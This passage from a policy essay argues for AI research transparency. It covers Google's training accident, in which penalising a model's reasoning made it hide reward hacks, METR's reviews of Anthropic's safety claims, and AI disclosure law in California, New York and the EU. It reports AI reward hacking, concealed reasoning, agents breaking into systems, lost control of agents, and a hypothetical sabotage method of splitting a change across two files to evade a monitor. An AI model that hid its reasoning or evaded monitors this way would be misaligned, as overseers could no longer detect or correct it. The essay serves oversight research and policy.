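The wording of the answers matters too. METR's case for trusting models' written reasoning relied partly on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained it to look legible. Those statements don't rule out accidental training, and the essay notes that several companies had reported training on their models' reasoning by mistake.

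### What Google's accident revealed

Google described a training error when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking, was mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning as well as to its work. Penalizing the reasoning can teach a model to stop cheating, or only to stop mentioning it in its reasoning.

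Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) contains the figures, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes at length. Google analysed a small training run that was not part of any production model:

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| words in the reasoning that relate to hacking | down 61% |
| features of the solutions that are associated with hacking | up 26% |
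| share of hacks that the model didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have thought that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably risen. If the features in the solutions track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were roughly 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

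The number of hacks the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80, while its use of hacking words fell by 61%. The model may often have still admitted to cheating but used milder language. In that case, a monitor that understands the reasoning would miss far fewer hacks than one that searches for keywords. Google may also have measured the two things on different samples. An outsider would need the transcripts to tell.

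These few numbers are a direct test of an assumption that many safety cases share, including METR's inference from its exercise at Anthropic. A model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning can learn to write down less of what it plans to do. Google cites the episode to explain why it doesn't penalise its models' reasoning. Outsiders can now ask every other developer whether any model in use was ever trained with a similar penalty.

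Readers can't judge from the figures how often such accidents happen at Google, or whether a large model would react as the small one did. Under total research transparency, a university could rerun both versions of the experiment with a weaker penalty, or with one that applied only some of the time, to see how much exposure a model can tolerate. The run was small, so a university might be able to afford this.

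A company's disclosures can also miss a weakness that nobody has thought to measure. Cheng points out that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better at controlling what appears in its reasoning than any current model. A model with this ability could more easily hide its plans from a monitor. No one noticed the ability when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet. A safety case that was reasonable at release may need to be reviewed when someone invents a better test.

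### Anthropic's eight claims and METR's verdict

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is a real example of a long safety argument. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, several with their own sub-claims, and a list of limitations. In simplified form:

| Claim | Anthropic's conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly |
| 2 | expected harm from known misalignment is low |
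| 3 | severe misalignment that nobody has noticed, and that affects most of a model's behaviour, is very unlikely |
| 4 | expected harm from unnoticed misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low |
| 5 | safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophe from the problems in claims 2 and 4 |
| 6 | safeguards are only somewhat likely to prevent catastrophe from the problem in claim 3 |
| 7 | the analysis of possible threats is sufficient |
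| 8 | risk from misalignment that someone engineered on purpose is low |

A reader can find a weak point without any secret information. The safety case depends heavily on claim 3, because Anthropic expresses so little confidence in the safeguards in claim 6. Anthropic supports claim 3 with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how it trained these particular models, and its tests of their alignment. It concludes that such misalignment is "very unlikely", but none of the four lines supports more than "unlikely", and two support only "somewhat unlikely".

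Four moderate pieces of evidence can together make a strong case if they are independent. If each cut the odds of misalignment threefold, together they would cut them about eightyfold, but if they all had the same blind spot, the total reduction might be little more than threefold. One possible shared blind spot, which Anthropic lists among the assessment's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. That would undermine the alignment tests, and probably also the experience with earlier models if Anthropic judged those models with similar tests. Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which might catch errors in the reasoning but adds little independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

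In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the overall claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned Anthropic models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They found the safeguards and alignment training much less persuasive. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the methods behind the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

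METR therefore accepted the conclusion largely because of something like claim 1 and gave much less weight to the rest. This makes the agreement less reassuring, because an argument that depends on a model's limited ability has to be made again for each more capable model, and Anthropic concedes as a limitation that the relevant abilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR's review also came out three months after the date it covered.

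Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version leaves out. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader who had only the public version would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much.

Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither, and METR changed only minor points after hearing the company's comments. Anthropic deserves some credit for allowing METR to tell the public that the hidden evidence was unfavourable. But the public learned only that it should trust the monitoring less. Without knowing what kind of behaviour got past the monitors, outside engineers couldn't suggest a repair or check whether another company had the same gap.

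### When the best evidence stays hidden

METR had much better access for its next assessment, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), from August 12 to October 29 Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers who could explain them. METR didn't ask to use the unreleased models.

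Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace wouldn't have surprised them. In METR's main analysis, a combined score from many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks gave rates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

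More analysts would help with a question like this, since the answer depends so much on the choice of method. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its conclusions depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa quotes it.

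Anthropic explained that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is serious while companies are racing, and it would still apply under filtered transparency, though not under total research transparency, which deliberately gives competitors this information. The AI Futures Project says the quality of public debate under filtered transparency would depend on the redactions. METR's assessment is probably the closest real example so far, and it shows how much a company might remove even when it cooperates with its reviewers.

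The redactions affected a question that mattered for Anthropic's policy, which was whether its July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risk from these models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

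Anthropic had also described the evidence differently in public and in private. In the public version of its August report, it said its research had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate but didn't show how close the estimate was to two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

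### Public critics and expert reviewers

People outside the companies disagree about whether expert reviewers like METR are independent enough. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of those people. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR also states that AI companies give it model access and tokens for its research.

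METR's verdicts don't seem to favour Anthropic. It called the company's evidence far from adequate and thought Anthropic might have passed a warning threshold without saying so. METR's review in May found that Anthropic's previous risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research. When Anthropic planned changes, METR published both the original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences, so that readers could see what had changed its mind. But if a reviewer's ties did soften a judgement, nobody could detect it from a redacted document. Publishing the evidence would address this better than finding reviewers with no ties, who may be rare in such a small field.

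Public critics have interests too. Rival companies would gladly expose each other's faults, but the AI Futures Project expects them all to be biased against rules for the whole industry. Some academics want grants from AI companies, and some campaigners want those companies shut down. Public evidence lets these critics, who are biased in different directions, check each other's work.

More critics also produce more false alarms. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during security tests. A first pass flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those and found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about, and no others as bad. An outsider who searched the same transcripts could easily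 find thousands that looked alarming and publish the worst-looking ones before anybody had explained them.

At 50 kilobytes each, all 481 million transcripts would take about nine months to leave an R&D datacentre at one megabyte per second. The 9.2 million flagged ones would take just over five days. Outsiders would therefore have to do the first search with programs inside the site, and their results would depend on how well they designed that search. Anthropic had this problem when its original scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. It discovered the fourth incident only while collecting material to share with METR, so a request for records from a small group of outsiders, working in private, helped to expose the error.

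Readers can also misinterpret numbers if they don't know where they came from. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR could question researchers about their experience and treated the polls as very loose evidence, since people can feel faster at their work without the company improving its models faster. Without that context, journalists would be more likely to report "12 times faster" than METR's cautious estimate of two. A company could reduce this problem by publishing its explanation with the data, but critics would have good reason to distrust it.

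Published safety documents might become less candid if their writers know that opponents will read every line. The two versions of Anthropic's estimate suggest that this already happens, because the company was franker in private about the chance that it had passed a factor of two. Without a private version, staff might avoid writing such sentences or discuss their doubts only in conversation. Total research transparency partly compensates by publishing the raw results, so that readers don't have to rely on the company's choice of words, but it can't reveal doubts that nobody wrote down.

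A public safety case can still contain material that is uncomfortable for the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the 186-page August report, picks out admissions that Anthropic had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure, trained directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and let agents with access to sensitive resources run unmonitored. A company writing purely for show would have left these out. But few people have the time and knowledge to find such admissions in a document this long for every release. In practice, public examination may be done by a few dozen enthusiasts, although AI systems could help them read.

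Expert and public review work best together. Expert reviewers can interview staff, learn what a measurement means and warn the public about misleading figures, and they could still do so under total research transparency. Public critics can check whether the reviewers' conclusions follow from the evidence and ask questions the reviewers never considered. In most of the cases described here, such as the monitor's missed examples or Google's training penalty, publishing the evidence would have done little harm to safety, even where it reduced a company's lead.

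A safety case about biological weapons can't be published in full. To show that its model can't help someone make such a weapon, a company has to test the model on dangerous questions, and it can't publish the answers that worry experts most. It could still publish the structure of the argument, the number of tests and the pass marks, while several groups of reviewers examine the answers in private. Those groups should have different employers and funders, because outsiders can't check the answers themselves.

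## What current law makes public and what companies may withhold

Anthropic voluntarily let METR review its safety case, but the law now requires some disclosure. California and the European Union require AI developers to publish certain safety documents and disclose more to officials, and New York will do the same from January 2027. None of the three requires developers to publish how they train their models.

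### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's *SB 53* requires these large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, decide whether to release a model, protect unreleased weights and manage the dangers of using their own models internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

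The company also has to publish a transparency report with each new model. The report gives basic facts, such as the model's languages and intended uses, and summarises the company's risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The company does not have to disclose the model's architecture, its training code or how it chose its data.

Other information goes only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large developers send it a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Journalists can't obtain these reports through a public records request. From 2027 the office will report annually to the legislature and governor, with anonymised, combined figures.

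A company may redact its published documents as needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It doesn't need outside approval, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. For example, a company might black out two paragraphs about its monitoring system and add a note that the details would help an attacker avoid detection.

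The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This rule is less effective against careful wording than against lies. For example, Anthropic's claim that its research had sped up by "less than" a factor of two was accurate but not very informative, and would probably be allowed.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year.

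### How California checks what companies disclose

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the thinking behind SB 53. Companies know the most about their technology, so the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and publish evidence about those practices, while officials check the companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues consider the law a first step and want it to produce evidence for later policies.

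SB 53 is weaker on verification than on disclosure. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom has since signed two laws, both in September. One sets criteria for recognising independent verification organisations, and the other creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. But SB 53 itself doesn't require any developer to hire an auditor.

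A lawsuit against OpenAI gives some idea of how much companies can leave out of their public disclosures. California's attorney general sued the company on November 16, 2026, over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The complaint alleges, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. A court has yet to examine these allegations. The state had subpoenaed OpenAI in September, so it has ways to seek information that a company hasn't published, at least after something has gone wrong.

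The suit relies on California's general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance. Even if OpenAI had reported all the remaining incidents to the state, the public would have seen only a number in an annual report, because SB 53 keeps incident reports confidential.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that became law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The changes replaced much of the original bill with California's wording, so the two states' laws cover the same models, require companies to publish nearly the same documents and allow redactions on the same grounds.

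The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's 15 days. Unlike California, New York requires large developers to tell a new office in its Department of Financial Services who owns them. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeated violations.

New York's office can also write new rules, including extra requirements to publish information, if it decides that they would help safety and transparency. The law mentions information about what happened after an incident as a possible subject. The office could, for instance, require companies to publish transcripts of attacks that their monitors missed. Using the same power to make a company publish all its training methods would be a stretch, and the company would certainly challenge that in court.

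Negotiations over New York's RAISE Act removed a useful check on what companies redact from their safety protocols. The original bill would have let the attorney general see the unredacted text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Under the final law, a company keeps that text for five years, but no official routinely reads it. Officials would probably have to open an investigation to find out whether a redaction hid a trade secret or a weakness.

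Both states also define a critical safety incident narrowly. Under New York's law it means one of four things, and California's definition for company reports is almost the same:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to model weights, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk actually causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

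If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and used them quietly, the developer would not have to report the theft to either state unless somebody was hurt. This is a strange gap in laws about catastrophic risk, because officials can't judge a company's security if they don't hear about thefts.

### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, most disclosures go to officials. Its rules for general-purpose models are strictest for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

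Every provider must prepare technical documentation that includes the model's architecture, its training methods, the main design choices and the origin of its data. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can ask for this documentation at any time. Companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version covering what the model can do and where it fails. The public receives only the summary of training content. Officials must keep any trade secrets and source code they see confidential.

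The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The code's safety chapter asks developers of systemic-risk models to give the AI Office a full safety framework and a report on each model, similar to a safety case. Developers need to publish summaries of these documents only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

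The code deals with stolen weights better than the American state laws do. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, to the AI Office within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

These rules became enforceable on August 2, 2026. On that date, according to Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model directly, order a company to correct a problem and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $10 billion could face a fine of $300 million, compared with $1 million in California. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, as Stan (2026) notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

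Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24. Before that, the office had depended heavily on what companies chose to tell it. Gao quotes Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

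In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendments postponed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in hiring, until December 2027, and the rules for AI inside regulated products until August 2028. They did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes cosmetic and thinks the EU has mainly given itself more time.

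Of existing laws, the European system comes closest to filtered transparency. Officials can see a company's methods, and the public gets an edited account. It is a much milder version, however, because no inspectors work permanently inside the companies.

### Why publishing methods doesn't count as open source in the EU

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act doesn't require developers of open-source models to prepare the technical documentation or the shorter version for other companies. To qualify for this exemption, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute it, and must publish "the weights, the information on the model architecture, and the information on model usage".

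A company that followed total research transparency would not qualify as open source under the Act because it would keep its weights secret, even though it would publish far more about its methods than most open-weight developers do. Releasing the weights with a description of the architecture could be enough to qualify, even if the training code stayed unpublished. inno3's *Open Source and AI* points out that the Act's definition guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical way to replicate the model.

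A frontier model wouldn't be exempt even if its weights were public, because the exemption excludes models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Recital 104* explains that an open licence isn't a sufficient reason to excuse such a model from its obligations. The exemption could cover the larger Olmo 3 model, which is below the systemic-risk threshold at roughly 10²⁴ training operations, but generally not models trained with ten times as many.

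Losing the exemption would create little extra work for a fully transparent company, because it would already have published most of what belongs in the documentation. It could send the AI Office a link and a few additional files. The incentive the rule creates matters more. Small developers can avoid paperwork in the EU by releasing weights, which nobody can take back, but they get no such benefit for explaining how they trained a model whose weights they keep secure.

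### American export rules and the Anthropic order

US export rules apply to knowledge as well as to physical goods. If a technology is on the government's control list, a company needs a licence to send the details to certain countries, and sometimes to share them with a foreign employee in the United States. Lawyers call sharing them with that employee a "deemed export".

The Export Administration Regulations exempt published information. Unclassified technology counts as published once anyone can obtain it, for example from a journal, an open conference or a website, and pass it on without restriction. The regulations also exempt fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily share and have not agreed to keep secret. If the government controlled a new training method, an American company would need a licence to email it privately to a laboratory in Beijing, but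 the laboratory could read it once it was on a public website.

The exemption also covers open-weight models, because their weights are public. A rule issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, made this explicit. It would have required licences to export the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, but not to export published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Under this approach, a company that published all its research but kept its weights closed could export its methods freely but might still need a licence to export the weights.

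The government used another way to control weights on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed letter", which notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department doesn't have to publish such a letter or invite comments before sending it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or to give any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

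The letter said officials feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and fix security risks and to cooperate with the government.

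Customers had never received the weights, which stayed on servers that Anthropic controlled. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as stretching laws about the transfer of sensitive technology to cover the mere use of a model. Congressman Sam Liccardo wrote to Lutnick six days after the order to question this new use of the law. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

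If using a model counts as an export, the Commerce Department could immediately stop a university researcher in Delhi from running experiments at an R&D datacentre by sending the operator a letter. The researcher could still read the published methods but couldn't use the model to test them. A law creating such datacentres would have to exempt supervised experiments from export licensing.

### The secret testing framework

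On June 2, ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would let the government examine their strongest models before release. Officials finished the framework at the end of July but haven't published it. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the order and the export controls together amount to licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licence requirement.

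*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that large companies had read the framework, while officials had left most open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. The secrecy could give large companies a commercial advantage, because smaller developers can't prepare for tests whose rules they haven't seen.

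In August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records unless an exemption applies. It then sued to enforce the request. In September, the government released 132 pages. They revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

The organisation then narrowed its request to the framework, the terms for companies that join a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE, the list of "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the programme. On October 30 the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld material, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31.

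The government cited exemptions for classified information, information protected by other laws and privileged internal documents. It didn't cite the exemption for companies' trade secrets to withhold the framework, which makes withholding the whole document hard to justify. Developers could train their models on the test questions if officials published them, but officials could presumably release any rules in the seven-page framework on who must submit a model, for how long and what happens if it fails. The government has also kept the programme's legal basis secret.

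### Trade secrets and the Monsanto case

A law that forced companies to publish their methods would conflict with trade secret protection. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. Training methods and weights can both qualify. Protection has no time limit, but it ends once the information becomes public. It also doesn't stop a rival from discovering the same method independently.

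The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered whether this requirement applies when the government reveals trade secrets.

Companies that want to sell a pesticide in the US must give the Environmental Protection Agency data on the pesticide's effects on health and the environment. Monsanto said it had spent more than $23.6 million on such data. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the agency could disclose health and safety data to the public and use one company's data when it considered another's application. Monsanto sued, and a lower court stopped the agency from applying the new provisions.

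The Supreme Court agreed that Monsanto's data was property, but held that compensation depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it handed the data over:

- Before October 22, 1972, the law made no promise of confidentiality, so Monsanto couldn't claim compensation.
- Between that date and September 30, 1978, the law promised to protect trade secrets. Disclosing data from these years could be a taking that required compensation.
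- From October 1, 1978, Monsanto knew the new rules and chose to submit data in return for permission to sell its products, so it couldn't claim compensation.

The Court also held that the disclosure served a public purpose, so Monsanto couldn't block it, even for data from the middle period. The company could only seek compensation afterwards.

If courts applied this reasoning to AI, Congress could probably require companies to publish methods they develop after the law takes effect, as a condition of some permission the companies want. Requiring them to publish methods they had already developed in secret would be more expensive, because some of these secrets might be worth hundreds of millions of dollars each. In the invented example from the discussion of incentives, publication cut a company's head start from eight months to two, which cost it $240 million in income.

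The compensation owed could fall quickly, though, because most AI methods don't stay exclusive for long. If Congress passed the law eight months before it took effect, rivals would have discovered that method by the time publication began. Pesticide data can stay valuable for decades, so a notice period would have made little difference in Monsanto's case.

Later cases weaken the government's position. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to report each brand's ingredients and let the state publish them. The companies got nothing new in return, since they were already selling cigarettes legally. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about a rule that made farmers give up part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court said that selling an ordinary product like raisins, unlike selling dangerous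 pesticides, is not a special benefit that the government can trade for someone's property.

Much would depend on whether judges see a frontier model as a dangerous product, like a pesticide, or an ordinary one, like raisins. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk supports the comparison to pesticides. But the US has no formal licence for AI models that a company could receive in exchange for publishing its methods. Under Plan A, permission to buy new chips could serve the same purpose. A company might reply that it had bought chips freely for years, and that the government was requiring it to publish its methods to regain a right it had just lost.

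The 1978 law let the EPA disclose health and safety data about pesticides but generally protected details of how companies manufactured them. The test results and transcripts behind an AI safety case resemble the health and safety data, while training methods resemble the manufacturing details. A law requiring companies to publish their safety evidence would therefore have a much closer precedent than one requiring them to publish all their research.

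Pesticide law also offers a way to pay inventors without public money. A company gets exclusive use of its data on a new active ingredient for ten years. For fifteen years after a company submits data, competitors who rely on it generally have to offer payment, and an arbitrator sets the amount if the two sides can't agree. Under total research transparency, the logs of each R&D datacentre could show who had used a published method. Such payments would partly answer Séb Krier's complaint about intellectual property, but they would also restore some of the reward for new algorithms that the AI Futures Project wants to reduce.

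### Current rules compared with full publication

The table gives the position in December 2026, with the proposal in the last row.

| Regime | Status | What the public gets | What officials get | Training methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | in force | safety frameworks, summaries of risk assessments | incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | may stay secret |
| RAISE Act | starts January 1, 2027 | nearly the same as under SB 53 | the same, with faster incident reports and details of ownership | may stay secret, though officials can add publication rules |
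| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | enforceable since August 2026 | summary of training content, sometimes summaries of safety reports | full technical documentation and access to models on request | open to officials only |
| US export rules | in force; the order to Anthropic withdrawn | whatever a developer publishes | licence applications | free to publish, with no duty to do so |
| US testing framework | complete but secret | nothing | early access to models from companies that take part | no known duty to publish |
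| Trade secret law | in force | nothing | nothing by itself | protected until they become public |
| Total research transparency | proposal only | nearly all research, some of the data | the same, plus monitoring of the datacentres | public almost immediately |

Every law in the table allows a company to publish its own methods, including its training code, while keeping its weights on secure servers.

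More states may follow California. Ziosi and colleagues write that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. All focus on publishing safety frameworks, and CSIS expects a federal bill to borrow from them.

Congress hasn't passed such a law. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to give the Department of Energy their code, training data and weights on request before releasing a model. Officials would see more than they do under the EU's rules, but the public would see little of it. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would override some state laws. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026),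 the company has promised to rewrite that part. Any federal bill that Congress doesn't pass by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

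## How public criticism could change government and company decisions

Laws such as SB 53 make safety documents public, but they don't require anyone to respond when a reader finds a mistake. Total research transparency would make far more information public. The AI Futures Project recommends it mainly because it expects governments and companies to make better decisions as a result, but that depends on what happens after publication.

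### From a flaw to a decision

In the invented safety case from the discussion of public examination, a monitor caught 95 of 100 planted sabotage attempts. Suppose a graduate student reads the five it missed and notices that each one splits a harmful change between two files. The company is about to let the model work on its research machines. Several things have to happen before the discovery makes anyone safer:

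| Step | In the example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| somebody finds the flaw | the student reads the five transcripts | nobody looks, or the transcripts aren't public |
| others confirm it | two more groups get changes past the monitor the same way | they can't afford the computing time, or the alarm is false |
| it reaches someone with power | a regulator's staff read the analysis | it gets lost among thousands of weaker complaints |
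| that person acts | the regulator suspends the model's use | the regulator has no authority, or trusts the company's reassurances |
| the company fixes the problem | it retrains the monitor | the new monitor catches changes split between two files but not three |

Even if no regulator acted, the company could fix the monitor within days, customers could leave, or a court could order a halt. A legislature could also change the law, though probably not before the model was obsolete. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends safety cases for a developer's own release decisions as well as for regulators, so the same flaw could matter to both.

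Publication helps most with finding and confirming flaws, but much of its benefit depends on whether officials act on them. As a hypothetical example, suppose outsiders can find and confirm 20% of serious flaws from a redacted report and 80% from the full evidence. If officials act on a quarter of confirmed flaws, publishing the full evidence raises the share of serious flaws that leads to action from 5% to 20%. If they act on all of them, the share rises from 20% to 80%. Publication may also make officials more likely to act, since ignoring a warning will look worse if journalists have read the same transcripts.

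The AI Futures Project acknowledges that evidence isn't enough. It says its own plan could fail even when the monitoring works, if regulators defer to the companies or approve weak safety cases because they want the project to succeed.

### Who advises the officials

Regulators under Plan A would have to answer hard technical questions, such as which abilities are still too dangerous to allow and whether to ban a design that learns from fewer examples but is easier to interpret. They would also have to judge whether a line of safety research is promising enough to justify the more capable models it would produce along the way.

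If research stays secret, a small group of officials has to make decisions about AI, and the only experts who know the latest evidence work for the companies under review. The officials can't show that evidence to anyone else. Even an honest engineer may underestimate a model's risks if their shares will rise when the model is released.

Officials could instead share the evidence with academics and rival companies without publishing it. A competitor has the skill to recognise a reckless experiment and a commercial reason to report it. But the government would still choose the reviewers, and rivals have a common interest in resisting rules that would bind them all. If every leading company advised against an expensive monitoring requirement, officials couldn't easily tell whether the requirement was useless or the companies only objected to its cost.

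Once the evidence is public, anyone can write a risk analysis, including people officials wouldn't have thought to invite. Officials still make the decision, but they can compare analyses by groups with different interests. *Total research transparency would be nice* adds that regulators wouldn't have to foresee every loophole, because informed outsiders could object as soon as a company broke the spirit of a rule.

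A government could get much of this improvement without publication by inviting fifty academics into an R&D datacentre under filtered transparency, which would break the companies' monopoly on advice. Full publication would also prevent officials from excluding critics they dislike. This matters most when the government itself wants the wrong answer, perhaps because its army already depends on the model.

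### Judging the regulator

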